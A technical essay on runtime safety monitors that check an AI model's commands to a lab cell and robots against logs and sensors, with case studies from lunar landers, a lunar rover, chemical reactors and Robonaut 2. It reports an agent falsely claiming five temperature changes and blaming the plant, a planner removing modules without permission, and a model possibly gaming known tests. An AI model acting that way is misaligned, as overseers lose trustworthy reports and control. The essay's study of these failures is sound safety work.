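In *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Multiple Sensor Modalities* (MEMOCODE 2024), Balakrishnan, Bernard and colleagues reject the fused estimate. They argue that fusion depends on assumptions about sensor errors that are hard to get right in complex surroundings, and that it usually doesn't account for sensor failures.

They simulated a factory floor with five workers and five robots, each robot inside a virtual fence. Radio tags and cameras both located the workers. The monitor counted a worker's position as consistent only if the two systems had stayed within 5 centimetres of each other for the past half second. Otherwise, it assumed the worker could be anywhere a person moving at top speed could have reached since the last consistent position. A robot stopped whenever a worker might have reached its fence.

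The cell could do the same with its level. When the log and the scale don't match, the monitor would start from the last level at which they matched and widen the range of possible levels by 2 litres for every minute the pump might have run. The range would soon become too wide for useful work, which would give staff a reason to fix the fault.

To test the 5-centimetre limit, Balakrishnan and colleagues used conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets an error limit from calibration runs. From 1,000 simulated samples, they concluded that a position that met this limit was probably within 80 centimetres of the true one. The intended confidence seems to be 95%, although the paper uses one symbol for both the failure probability and the 5-centimetre tolerance. Agreement within 5 centimetres therefore does not show that the position is accurate to 5 centimetres, and a fence would need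 a margin of about 80 centimetres. The radio errors came from a standard noise formula based on product specifications, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy in a real factory, where metal reflects the signals.

### Two landers that misjudged their altitude

On 26 April 2023, the Japanese company ispace tried to land its Hakuto-R spacecraft on the Moon. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the lander passed over the rim of a crater, where the ground drops by about 3 kilometres. The measured altitude rose sharply and no longer matched the lander's estimate. The software wrongly treated the difference as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor from then on. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre a second when it calculated that it had reached the ground, but it was still about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out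 of fuel, and then fell.

SpaceNews reported that the rejected sensor was a laser rangefinder, and Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation* says its measurements were correct. ispace had included the filter to keep the lander stable if the sensor failed. After completing the critical design review in February 2021, the company had changed the landing site from a flat plain to a crater more than 80 kilometres wide, and its simulations didn't adequately cover the terrain on the new route.

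The filter checked whether two sources agreed within a tolerance. The software's mistake was to always choose its own estimate when they disagreed, because a disagreement doesn't show which source is wrong. In the cell, a monitor with this rule would ignore the scale's reading of 17.0 and keep the log's upper limit of 15.9. If the scale was right, the next 4.1 litres of feed would make the vessel overflow.

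The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016 after a bad sensor reading contaminated a good one. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *EXOMARS 2016*, the agency's inquiry report, gives the sequence:

1. The parachute opened, and the lander swung so fast that its rotation sensor reached the top of its range.
2. While the sensor's warning flag stayed on, the software assumed constant rotation at the maximum rate. The lander was really swinging back and forth, so its calculated orientation ended up about 165 degrees wrong, almost upside down.
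3. The radar altimeter measured the distance to the ground. The software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the calculated tilt to get the altitude. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so the result was negative.
4. The software compared the radar with its other estimates, and the check failed for more than five seconds. It then used the radar anyway, because the lander couldn't land without it, and didn't question the orientation.
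5. With a negative altitude, the software released the parachute and shut off the thrusters after three seconds. The lander was still about 3.7 kilometres up, and it hit the ground at roughly 150 metres a second.

ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) confirms that the radar worked correctly. Both design teams had assumed that a disagreement would mean the altimeter was faulty, but the altimeter was right in both landings.

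Simple checks would have caught the error. The inquiry recommended several, including checks that altitude isn't negative and doesn't drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second. Receiving radar echoes at all showed that the lander wasn't upside down.

More careful verification of the code might not have helped. ESA's software specialists found that the program had performed as expected, so a proof that it matched its specification could have succeeded. The team had one parameter wrong: they believed that the warning flag stayed on for 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds.

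### What fusion offers

Fusion remains the standard approach in robotics, partly because it reduces sensor noise. Suppose the scale's random error has a standard deviation of 0.17 litres. A single reading is then more than 0.3 litres too high about once in 28 times, and if the monitor acts on it, work stops unnecessarily. An observer with a gain of 0.2 reduces the noise to a third, so an error that large almost never happens. But the observer also responds more slowly to real changes. If somebody pours in a jug of water, the estimate needs about ten readings to register 90% of it.

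Tighter estimates also let the monitor approve more requests. Suppose the model requests another 3.5 litres when the scale reads 16.2. The vessel could reach 20.2 litres under the cautious limit of 16.7, so the monitor refuses. It could reach only 19.9 litres under the Kalman filter's limit of 16.4, so the monitor approves the same request.

Fusion can also estimate quantities that no single sensor measures. The scale can't distinguish a leak from a short delivery by the pump, and the log records neither. By comparing the scale's readings with the log over many feeds and idle periods, a filter can estimate both the leak and the pump's error. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, that a camera image may show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact with the gripper uncertain. A robot's sensors also differ in speed, noise and delay.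 A monitor with rules about grip force may have no practical alternative to fusion.

### Keeping fusion outside the trusted layer

The fusion program can run on another computer and send its estimate to the monitor, which checks it against simple limits. In the example, the estimate should lie between 14.1 and 16.7 litres, the cautious range that the monitor calculates for itself. It should also rise no faster than the pump can deliver. The monitor ignores any estimate that fails either check.

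These checks limit the damage from a faulty estimate but don't make the estimate safe to use for approvals. If the vessel holds 16.7 litres and the fusion program reports 14.1, the estimate passes the checks. The monitor would then allow another 5.9 litres, bringing the total to 22.6. To be safe without trusting the program, the monitor has to keep using 16.7 for the overflow rule, which gives up the extra room that fusion was meant to provide.

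The AI model can still use the estimate to plan its requests, and staff can use it as an early warning of a leak. The monitor can also use the estimate to make a verdict stricter, since a wrong estimate then causes only a needless refusal.

Alternatively, the monitor can approve feeds on the fused estimate and leave the float switch near the rim to cut off the pump. The claim that the vessel won't overflow then depends on the switch, and a bad estimate normally causes only an interrupted feed. But if the switch fails on 1% of demands, the designer can't claim less than a 1% chance of overflow for a feed that the estimate wrongly approved. To claim that at most 1 in 100,000 feeds will overflow, the designer would also have to show that the estimate causes a wrong approval at most once in 1,000 feeds, and that the two failures are independent. That would put the fusion program back in the trusted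 layer. A second simple sensor of a different kind may be a cheaper way to reach the same figure.

*SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) applies the Simplex architecture to robots, with a decision module that can switch to a safe controller. The paper suggests that this controller could use only reliable sensors. In the paper's simulated drone, however, the decision module bases its decisions on the drone's location, so whatever calculates the location must be trusted too.

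A backup of this kind works only if the monitor can safely interrupt the action. It can stop a feed halfway, but it can't take back a reagent that a syringe has already injected. The monitor has to apply the cautious limit before it approves a command like that.

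## Choosing a source for each rule and acting on disagreement

The right source of evidence for a rule depends on how fast the variable can change, how fast a sensor can measure it, and whether anyone can undo the action at stake. A designer can work through four questions for each variable:

1. Can anything except an approved command change it? If nothing can, and the machine carries out its commands reliably, the log is enough.
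2. How soon could drift use up the margin? If that takes hours, the monitor can work from the log and re-reference at intervals. If the variable can change suddenly, the monitor needs a reading just before the action, and often during it.
3. Is the next action reversible? If not, the monitor should take a reading even when the log's error bound looks small enough, because the bound leaves out larger disturbances such as a jug of water.
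4. Can a sensor decide the question in time? If none can, the monitor has to refuse the command, or the designer has to add a physical safeguard.

EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines process safety time as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does nothing (*Process Safety Time*). *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) cites the usual rule of thumb that the protection should respond in less than half this period, and treats the choice of half as a judgement about how cautious to be. The cell's stop point of 19.5 litres, calculated earlier, fails this test because the pump delivers the last half litre in 15 seconds, and the scale, monitor and pump together may take 14 seconds to react. A stop point of 19 litres passes because it leaves 30 seconds.

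For the cell, the four questions give these answers:

| Variable | What else can change it | How long the log stays usable | Action at stake | Available measurement | Source to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | A person or a jam | No time at all | Heating while somebody can reach in; a burn is permanent | Door switch, in well under a second | The switch, before and during heating |
| Level | Leaks, a kinked hose, a jug of water | 30 minutes of pumping or 54 idle | Feeding, reversible until the vessel overflows; heating a bare element, which can destroy it | Float switches almost at once, scale within 10 seconds | Log to predict the next level; scale and switches to approve |
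| Temperature | Heat loss, a reaction | Indefinitely for warm water with a 5 °C allowance; perhaps minutes for a reacting mixture | Heating, reversible for water but not for a batch that it would spoil | Thermometer, in seconds | Thermometer; log to set the end time of each heater run |
| Contents | A wrong bottle, residue from the last batch | No time at all if nobody checked the bottle | Adding a reagent, which is permanent | Barcode on the bottle, in seconds; chemical analysis, often much slower | Log of additions, with a barcode check before each one |

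The monitor relies on the log most for the vessel's contents, because the cell's sensors can barely distinguish one liquid from another. The lower float switch and the scale do provide one useful check. When rising liquid first trips the switch, the vessel holds about 5 litres, so the scale should show 5 kilograms for water but only about 4 for ethanol. This would expose a swapped bottle of solvent, but only after 5 litres had gone in. It would not distinguish water from a dilute acid, so the barcode check still has to come first. A barcode identifies only the label, so if somebody has refilled the bottle with something else, the monitor will record the wrong liquid.

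### What counts as reversible

Classical planning theory calls an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the starting state. *POLAR* (2026), which scores the risks of software agents' actions, treats reversibility as a matter of degree. A yes-or-no label on each command is too crude for the cell. Three litres of water fed into an empty vessel drain away in 90 seconds, but the same amount fed into a half-finished batch may ruin it, and draining the vessel loses the batch as well. The designer should therefore classify each command together with the state in which it would run, and treat doubtful cases as irreversible.

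Whether an action is irreversible also depends on the available equipment. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, by Huang, Wei and colleagues, calls an action irreversible if the robot can't restore the earlier state with its own reversible actions. A visiting crew could replace a damaged connector, but a rover that can't do so has to treat the damage as permanent.

### The asymmetric rule

Huang and colleagues built their rule for a rover that maintains an unstaffed base near the Moon's south pole, with a language model planning the work. In one mission, a module in a power unit has failed, and the spare listed in the inventory doesn't work either. The only working modules are in units that are still live. Removing a module permanently damages its connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth. Permission takes about five minutes to arrive, and Earth will soon sink below the horizon.

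The rover's software marks every fact as true, false or undecided. It starts with a few trusted facts, such as surveyed positions. After that, only measurements can determine whether a fact is true or false. The planner may base guesses on the inventory, but neither the inventory nor the planner's claims can change a mark. After each action, the software uses measurements such as joint angles and camera images to judge whether each intended effect happened. A controller's message that it has finished doesn't count as evidence. If the evidence is inconclusive, the software marks the fact as undecided, even if it was previously marked true or false.

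The software then applies a different standard to each kind of action:

| State of a precondition | Reversible action | Irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| True | May run | May run |
| Undecided | May run on a guess | Must wait for a measurement |
| False | Refused | Refused |

An action has to pass this test for all its preconditions. The rover can reach for a module in the slot where the inventory lists it, because finding the slot empty wastes only seconds. If an attempt based on a guess fails, the software won't use the same guess again until a measurement confirms it.

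When the planner proposes an irreversible action with undecided preconditions, the software looks for the least demanding set of readings that would settle them all before any deadline. It schedules a request to Earth before a reading that can wait. If no set of readings can settle the preconditions in time, the software stops the mission in what the paper calls a certified hold. The software names the blocked action, and a proof shows that no policy with the same measurements could safely carry it out during the rest of the mission.

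### The safety theorem

The main theorem states that whenever the software starts an irreversible action, all the action's listed preconditions are true in reality. This holds for any planner and any inventory, however wrong, under these assumptions:

- The trusted starting facts are true.
- Actions change only the facts listed as their effects, and readings change nothing.
- Any fact that can change without an action is on a separate list. The software reads everything on that list just before each action, and nothing on it changes between the reading and the action.
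- Every sensor reading is correct, and so is every conclusive judgement about an action's effects.

The proof is by induction. The marks agree with reality at the start. Correct readings, and correct judgements after actions, keep them in agreement. An inconclusive judgement only changes a mark to undecided, so it cannot introduce an error. The marks therefore never contradict reality. Since an irreversible action requires every precondition to be marked true, every precondition is true when the action is taken.

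The monitor still needs the command log. If a measured fact isn't on the separate list, the monitor treats it as settled until a later action changes it, so it uses the log to update the state from a measured starting point. In the cell, the door and the level belong on the list because people and leaks can change them. Somebody can still open the door just after the reading, so the door switch should also cut the heater's power directly.

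The theorem doesn't protect against a precondition the designer forgot. It also relies on the assumption that a reversible action fails harmlessly if a precondition is false. This is true of a gripper that closes on an empty slot, but a pump will keep feeding a full vessel, so the cell's monitor has to treat a feed as irreversible whenever it might cause an overflow.

### Results with a simulated rover

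Most tests were quick trials of a simulated rover in a simplified world, with a search program as the planner. The full runs used a physics simulation of the rover and its sensors, with the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the planner. Huang and colleagues compared the asymmetric rule with a rule of verifying every precondition and a rule of acting on any assumption not known to be false. They counted an action as hazardous if it was irreversible and at least one precondition was false.

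| Rule | Trials with a hazardous action, correct readings | Median time in full runs, relative to the fastest run of the same mission |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | 0 of 21,000 | 1.10 |
| Verify everything | 0 of 21,000 | 1.50 |
| Act on assumptions | About 7% of 21,000 | 1.13 |

The zero for the asymmetric rule follows from the theorem, because these trials satisfied its assumptions. It mainly tests whether the software implements the rule correctly, including in trials where every inventory entry was false or every plan with an irreversible action contained a deliberate fault.

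The 7% is a rough measure of what the extra check prevents. Huang and colleagues replayed all 2,033 trials, some with sensor errors, in which acting on assumptions had led to a hazardous action. In 1,405, the false precondition had never been checked, and in 616, an earlier check had been inconclusive. A false inventory entry was responsible in only 12, so a more accurate inventory would have prevented few of these actions.

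The full runs are a better test of the assumptions because the simulated sensors could be wrong. The asymmetric rule caused no hazardous action in 58 runs, though this result is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%. In these runs the software withheld 23 irreversible actions, including 19 that the language model had proposed in normal operation and four that the researchers had inserted. With the rule that acts on assumptions, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals in 36 runs, and eight were hazardous. It handed over cargo onto an occupied stand six times, and each time the cargo ended up on the ground, where the rover couldn't retrieve it. It also removed two modules from live units without permission.

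### The cost of checking

In 17 of the 19 cases where the software needed readings before an irreversible action, one 5.7-second reading of a serial plate was enough. In the other two, the rover had to put down the item it was holding, read its plate and pick it up again, which took over two and a half minutes.

Preparing for a reading can take much longer than the reading itself. In one delivery mission, the rover needed to read a plate after it had picked up its cargo, but it could do so only with an empty gripper. Putting the cargo back, reading the plate and picking the cargo up again took about eight minutes. A designer should include this preparation when working out whether a sensor reading will arrive in time for the monitor to decide. The cell's float switch needs no preparation, but a technician sampling a hot vessel may first have to let the vessel cool.

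Verifying everything can also leave a machine stuck. In 319 trials under that rule, the rover ran out of planning attempts while the contents of its gripper, if any, were unknown. Reading a plate required an empty gripper, and putting the item down required a support that was known to be free. A search of 30 such states found no way out of 29 of them. The asymmetric rule avoided this because the rover could try putting the item down. The cell could get stuck in a similar way if its level sensors fail and "open drain" requires a known level, because the monitor then can't approve the one command that would establish the level by emptying the vessel.

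However, the looser standard for reversible actions is risky when an action classed as reversible can't be undone. The rover dropped an item in 10 of 196 attempts to pick something up or put it down. The rule classed most of these actions as reversible, but the rover could not lift an item off the ground, and five runs under the asymmetric rule ended for that reason. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), which describes agents that operate ordinary software, recommends checking reversible actions too, because there may be no way to undo them. The cell's monitor can follow this advice wherever a check is quick, as with the door switch, and guess only where checking is slow and a failed attempt is harmless.

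### When the readings are wrong

In the full runs, 40 of 5,537 sensor values (0.72%) were wrong. To see how much error the rule could tolerate, Huang and colleagues added random errors to the simpler trials. No hazardous action occurred in 5,000 trials with error rates from 0.1% to 2%. Hazardous actions occurred in 2 of 1,000 trials at a 5% error rate and in 4 of 1,000 at 10%.

The rates stay low because most wrong readings do no harm. Suppose the cell's door switch is wrong 1% of the time, and the door is open for 5% of heater requests. If the two are independent, the monitor approves heating with the door open in 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000.

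Retries weaken this protection, as they do for any check that errs at random, so the monitor should stop accepting requests after a few refusals until somebody has checked the door. The trials also drew each error independently, so the results for 5% and 10% don't apply to a stuck switch, which repeats the same error, or to an attacker, who can choose when to cause an error.

### Responding to a disagreement

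Once a comparison of the log and the sensors has raised an alarm, the monitor needs a response that is safe whichever source is right. It has several options:

| Response | Example in the cell | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Reject "heater on" | A heater that is already on stays on |
| Slow down | Approve half a litre of feed at a time and weigh the vessel after each | Fails if the scale is the faulty part |
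| Re-measure | Check the scale against the float switch | Takes time; repeating the same sensor may repeat its error |
| Hold | Turn off the feed and heater, and keep the door shut | A reacting mixture keeps changing |
| Stop | Cut power to the whole cell | Also cuts any cooling or stirring |
| Call a person | Ask a technician to inspect the vessel | The technician may arrive too late |

Whether the monitor should act or investigate first depends on what the machine is doing. Suppose the log gives 6 litres and the scale shows 3. If the heater is off, the monitor can refuse to turn it on while it checks the float switch. If the heater is on, the monitor should switch it off before investigating, because a bare element overheats quickly. Switching it off does little harm if the scale turns out to be wrong.

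*ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for governing automated systems, treats taking away a controller's authority and physically stopping the machine as separate actions. For example, the monitor can refuse all new commands from the AI model while a robot arm finishes putting down a flask, which *ARC-2* calls completing the task to a safe intermediate state. The proposal still allows an immediate stop if the machine breaks a hard safety limit.

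### When stopping or restarting is dangerous

The industrial standard IEC 60204-1, as Gao and colleagues summarise it, defines three ways to stop a machine. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. Cutting the power is usually right for the cell's feed pump, but it could be wrong for a robot arm, which may drop what it is carrying.

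A walking robot falls if it loses power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore defines the safe state as standing still in balance, and requires a person to acknowledge every stop before the robot can move again. ISO's safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots is still a committee draft.

Even a controlled stop can fail if it comes at the wrong moment. Sun, Pan and colleagues simulated emergency stops at many points in a task where a humanoid takes an object from a cart and carries it away (*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, 2026). When they sampled these points evenly, about 28% of the stops ended in a fall or collision. The risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object.

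They then trained a neural network to predict whether a stop would succeed. On movements recorded from a real robot, it correctly classified 94% of the unsafe moments and 70% of the safe ones, judged against simulated stops. A monitor that acted on these predictions would interrupt a lot of safe work and still miss some danger. For a laboratory arm with a fixed routine, the designer may be able to list the unsafe moments by hand, such as when the arm is holding an open flask over a hotplate.

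In a chemical reactor, restoring the expected state can cause an accident. AIChE's *What If Your Agitator Fails?* (2018), a safety bulletin from the American chemical engineers' institute, describes a 1993 accident at a reactor in Germany. Batches normally needed cooling while caustic soda was added, but this batch needed steam to stay warm. The agitator, which stirs the mixture, was off, so the chemicals had not mixed properly. When staff turned it on, the chemicals reacted quickly and the temperature passed 160 °C. A relief valve released 10 cubic metres of the contents over the surrounding area, including nearby homes.

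An operator at a resin plant in Columbus, Ohio, added solvent at 21 °C to a batch at about 221 °C, then noticed that the agitator had stopped. AIChE's *The Agitator Stopped! Now What?* (2023) explains that the operator switched the agitator back on because it was supposed to run during cooling. The solvent mixed with the hot resin and vaporised, and the vapour escaped and exploded. One employee died and eight others needed medical attention.

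If the cell had a stirrer, a monitor designed to make the machine match its log could repeat this mistake. "Stirrer on" therefore needs its own precondition, unlike "heater off". AIChE advises operators to get technical help before restarting an agitator, and to find out how long it was off, what went into the vessel during that time, and how the temperature and pressure changed. The command log can list the approved additions, but the monitor needs a sensor on the stirrer to detect when it stopped.

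### Calling a person

A monitor that asks for help too readily can overwhelm the people who answer. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* tested a gate that can authorise a command, reject it or ask a person for missing information. On a benchmark of 230 robot tasks, neither the gate nor GPT-4o, an older language model deciding alone, authorised any unsafe commands. The gate asked for help with about 5% of the safe commands, and GPT-4o asked for help with about 48%. In a laboratory, questions at GPT-4o's rate could lead staff to switch off the monitor, much as false alarms contributed to one laboratory's decision to give up its safety sensors.

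Even a system that rarely requests confirmation from a person can cause a backlog if one event affects many machines. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes request confirmation that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests delayed the answers and added to the congestion.

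SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 of the cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waiting for help was reasonable for one car, but it became dangerous when so many did it at once.

The same could happen on a smaller scale in a laboratory. If one technician looks after 30 cells, each call takes five minutes, and a brief power cut triggers a call from every cell at once, the last cell waits almost two and a half hours. *ARC-2* would require the designer to state in advance who is qualified to take over, how long the machine may wait, and what it does if nobody answers. A vessel of warm water can be left with its heater and feed off, but a reacting mixture may need cooling that keeps running without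 anyone's approval.

### Robonaut 2

The safety monitor on Robonaut 2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station, kept interrupting the robot's work. Springs in the leg joints let the robot measure the force on each joint and limit it near astronauts. The force calculation depended on position sensors, which sometimes started up with an error of about 120 degrees. The control system then calculated a dangerously high force from the false position and froze the robot in the middle of a task. The robot blocked part of a confined space until ground controllers found the cause.

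The alarm could not be ignored, because the force might have been real. In *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2*, Kempa, Zhang and colleagues set out to distinguish the cases automatically. They could not send up new hardware, so they fitted a monitor into the spare space on the programmable chip that already controlled the knee. The chip receives readings from two position sensors in the joint and an encoder that tracks the motor.

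Their first rule was a vote. If the position sensors differed by more than 1 radian (57 degrees), the one that disagreed with the encoder was considered faulty. Then a Robonaut on the ground developed the same problem, and its recordings showed that the rule wouldn't work. During the fault, the encoder reading jumped to 998 radians, an impossible value, so it couldn't be used to tell which position sensor was wrong.

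The team rewrote the rule to look for the sensor that had jumped. It divides the joint's circle into six regions of about 60 degrees each. When the encoder reading becomes impossible, the monitor compares each position sensor's region before and after that moment and identifies the sensor that changed region as faulty. A false shift of 120 degrees always crosses a boundary. The joint can also cross a boundary in normal movement, but the encoder reading stays plausible then, so the monitor doesn't report a fault.

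The monitor detected recorded faults that the team played through real Robonaut hardware, and it raised no false alarms in normal operation. The tests took place on the ground, and the rule covers only this known fault, which occurs when a parked joint is switched on. The monitor also left little room on the chip, raising logic use from 51% to 80% and the number of memory blocks in use from 2 to 27 out of 32.

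The cell's monitor could use the timing of a change in the same way. If the scale's reading rises by 3 kilograms in one second while the pump is off, the change is too fast for a small leak or for the pump, which needs 90 seconds to deliver that much water. Probably somebody has put a tool on the lid or the scale has failed. A slow, steady change suggests a leak. The technician can use either diagnosis to decide where to look first, but the monitor should keep the heater off until the technician has confirmed the level.

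## Testing whether the monitor's picture matches the machine

Before the design is accepted, a tester should cause faults on the real machine and time the monitor's response. In the cell, the tester can do this safely with cold water, a tray under the vessel, and a lamp wired in place of the heating element. The tester also needs a way to read the actual water level without the monitor, such as a marked glass tube on the side of the vessel.

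Each test in this table starts just after the tester has verified the level:

| Fault | What the tester does | What should happen | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected actuator | Unplug the pump at 4 litres, request 3 minutes of feed, then request heat | Monitor refuses heat and raises an alarm, because the scale hasn't followed the log | Refusal within 1 second; alarm before the feed's end time |
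| Jammed actuator | Bridge the pump's controller so that the pump keeps running after a feed | Monitor cuts the pump's power | Pump stops within 15 seconds of the level passing 19 litres |
| Unlogged inflow | Pour 3 litres into a vessel that holds 10 | Monitor raises an alarm and uses the higher level for feed requests | 15 seconds |
| Frozen sensor | Hold the scale's signal at 6 litres during a 3-minute feed | Monitor raises an alarm and keeps the log's higher level for the overflow rule | Before the feed ends |
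| Offset sensor | Put a 2-kilogram weight on the lid at 4.5 litres, then request heat | Monitor refuses heat because the lower float switch is dry, and raises an alarm | Refusal within 1 second; alarm within 15 |
| Delayed sensor | Delay the scale's signal by 30 seconds during a feed | Monitor rejects readings more than 10 seconds old and stops the feed | 14 seconds after the last fresh reading |
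| Restart | Cut the monitor's power one minute into a 5-minute feed and restore it two minutes later | Pump and heater switch off; monitor then treats level and temperature as unknown and refuses feed and heat | Pump stops within 4 seconds; refusals last until somebody verifies the state |

The tester should run the jammed-pump test once with the upper float switch bypassed and once with the monitor's stop line disconnected. Otherwise, one working protection could hide the failure of the other.

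The tester should also find the smallest inflow that the monitor detects. A monitor that detects 3 litres of water poured in from a jug may miss a slow inflow of 0.1 litres a minute, twice the leak the designer assumed. If the starting measurement is accurate to 0.3 litres and the scale to 0.5, the log and the scale could appear to agree for 32 minutes while the vessel gained 3.2 litres.

The delay test shows that comparing the log with the scale isn't enough to detect late readings. A 30-second delay puts the scale only 1 litre behind during a feed, and the two can differ by 1.1 litres even when everything works. The monitor therefore also has to check the age of each reading, so the scale must send a timestamp or a counter with it.

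### Fault tests on a two-channel emergency stop

Wen and Tan (2026), in *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System on a high-performance system-on-chip*, ran similar tests on a prototype emergency stop. Two processors of different types each read the stop button and send each other their state every 5 milliseconds. If the states differ for 30 milliseconds, the processor that detects the mismatch enters a fault state and stays there until somebody resets it.

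Wen and Tan unplugged each of one processor's two inputs in turn, then used software commands to make that processor report a fault in each of its two internal channels. The other processor detected all four faults. The results were the same when they swapped the two processors' roles.

Unplugging the inputs gave stronger evidence than the software commands did. The commands set the fault flag directly, so they tested the reaction to a flag but not whether a self-test could find damaged memory or a faulty processor. Typing "scale fault" into a test console in the cell would be a similar shortcut, and would test much less than holding the scale's real signal steady.

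The prototype can't detect a fault that affects both processors in the same way. It also doesn't measure its own outputs, so it would miss a failure in the path from its stop decision to the machine. Wen and Tan credit the design with detecting 99% of dangerous input and output failures, but that figure comes from a table in the safety standard, not from their tests.

### Why the monitor's log can't grade the monitor

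When a kinked hose leaves 3 litres in the vessel while the record shows 6, the monitor approves the heater and logs no violation. Counting logged violations is therefore a poor test, since a monitor that detects nothing would get a perfect score.

An AI agent's account of its own work is also unreliable. In a live run described in *Narrow and Deep* (2026), an agent controlling a chamber's temperature issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes, but reported five changes to the temperature setting during that time. For four of them, it gave values it claimed to have read back. It noticed twice that the setting hadn't changed, and both times it blamed the plant. A command log can expose false reports like these.

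The evaluation of *LabGuard* shows how an outside check helps, and how it can fall short. In the main simulated tests, the guard counted the violations itself, and logged 0.2 to 0.6 per episode. The unguarded robot had nothing to count its violations, so these figures can't show how many the guard prevented. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a controlled pouring test, designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, and scored the recorded runs afterwards, both with and without the guard:

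| | Without the guard | With the full guard |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that completed the task | 10% | 40% |
| Violations per episode | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Collisions per episode | 1.9 | 0.5 |

Each version ran for only 30 episodes, so the success rates represent 3 and 12 completed tasks. The fall in violations is encouraging, but the check is less independent than the paper claims. According to the appendix, the check replays each run through the same compiled rules that the guard uses. This makes the two versions comparable, but if a rule is wrong or missing, the guard and the check will both miss the violation.

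In another of the paper's tests, the guard caught only 54 of 70 scripted unsafe scenarios, even with rules compiled from human-reviewed labels. The other 16 involved hazards, such as reactions that give off heat, for which the guard had no suitable type of rule.

The guard also got the contents of each container from the simulator, so the pouring test provides little evidence about whether a monitor's record would match a real laboratory. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* tested how well a monitor's picture matches the machine by comparing sensor readings with the simulator's true state. The overall error rate was 0.72%, but one sensor was much less reliable. Readings of serial plates were wrong 0.57% of the time, while the camera check of whether the gripper held anything was wrong in 3 of 64 cases, or 4.7%. A reviewer should ask for the error rate of each sensor, particularly those used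 to decide on irreversible actions.

A real cell has no simulator to supply the true state, so the tester has to compare the monitor's record with readings from an instrument that the monitor can't access. The AI model shouldn't have access to this instrument or know which fault is coming, because it might then avoid the commands that the test needs. In its biology laboratory, *Words to World* (2026), a benchmark for language models in simulated physical environments, hides the true contents of the containers and the schedule of faults from the model.

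### Measuring drift on the real machine

The designer assumed the error in the cell's calculated level grows by at most 0.05 litres a minute with the pump off and 0.09 with it on. A technician can check these figures against the gap the monitor records at each re-referencing.

Suppose the calculated and measured levels differ by 2.1 litres after an idle hour. The measurements at the start and end may each be wrong by 0.3 litres, so the real drift was between 1.5 and 2.7 litres, or 0.025 to 0.045 litres a minute, which is within the bound. A difference of 2.7 litres would not show whether the drift was within the bound, because it could be anywhere from 0.035 to 0.055 litres a minute. A two-hour test would halve the uncertainty in the drift rate.

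Nuclear plants use the same method to check their instruments. Monticello Nuclear Generating Plant's *Instrument Drift Analysis, Barksdale B2T-A12SS Pressure Switches* uses calibration records for eight switches from 1971 to 2003. For each interval between calibrations, the analysts subtracted the setting technicians left at the first calibration from the setting they found at the next. The differences had a standard deviation of 8.22 psi. The analysts multiplied this by 2.143 to get a limit of 17.6 psi, which should cover 95% of drift values with 95% confidence.

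The plant wanted to allow up to 30 months between calibrations. The longest intervals with enough data averaged 23.9 months, so the analysts scaled the limit up in proportion, to 22.2 psi. The plant's safety calculations allowed for 23.0 psi in one use of the switches and 24.5 psi in the other, so the longer interval was acceptable, though the margin in the first use was only 0.8 psi.

The analysts left out data from a switch that had evidently failed before its calibration in August 1989. The plant didn't replace it until April 1991. Excluding a broken switch is reasonable when estimating ordinary drift, but the resulting limit gives no protection against a switch that breaks.

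The NRC's *Changes in Technical Specification Surveillance Intervals to Accommodate a 24-Month Fuel Cycle* (1991) sensibly says that a plant should extend the time between calibrations only if drift has rarely, if ever, exceeded its limit. A failed calibration also casts doubt on earlier decisions. PNNL's *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension* notes that the sensor could have been out of calibration for almost the whole interval. If the cell's scale fails its annual check, up to a year of approvals may have relied on bad readings.

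The direction of the drift matters as well as its size. The NRC's *Evaluation of Instrument Setpoints During Modifications* (1989) describes an inspection at the Indian Point plant, where some instruments kept drifting the same way between calibrations. The plant had combined their errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which is valid only when the errors' directions are random. In the cell, this method would combine a pump error of 0.4 litres and a leak of 0.3 litres into a total of 0.5 litres. If both always raise the level, the real total is 0.7 litres.

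The measurements should cover the worst conditions assumed for the error bound, as well as the highest and lowest room temperatures and the thickest liquid the cell's operating rules permit. If worn valves leak 0.08 litres a minute in a cold room, the safe idle interval falls from 54 minutes to about 34, even if the average leak is only 0.03.

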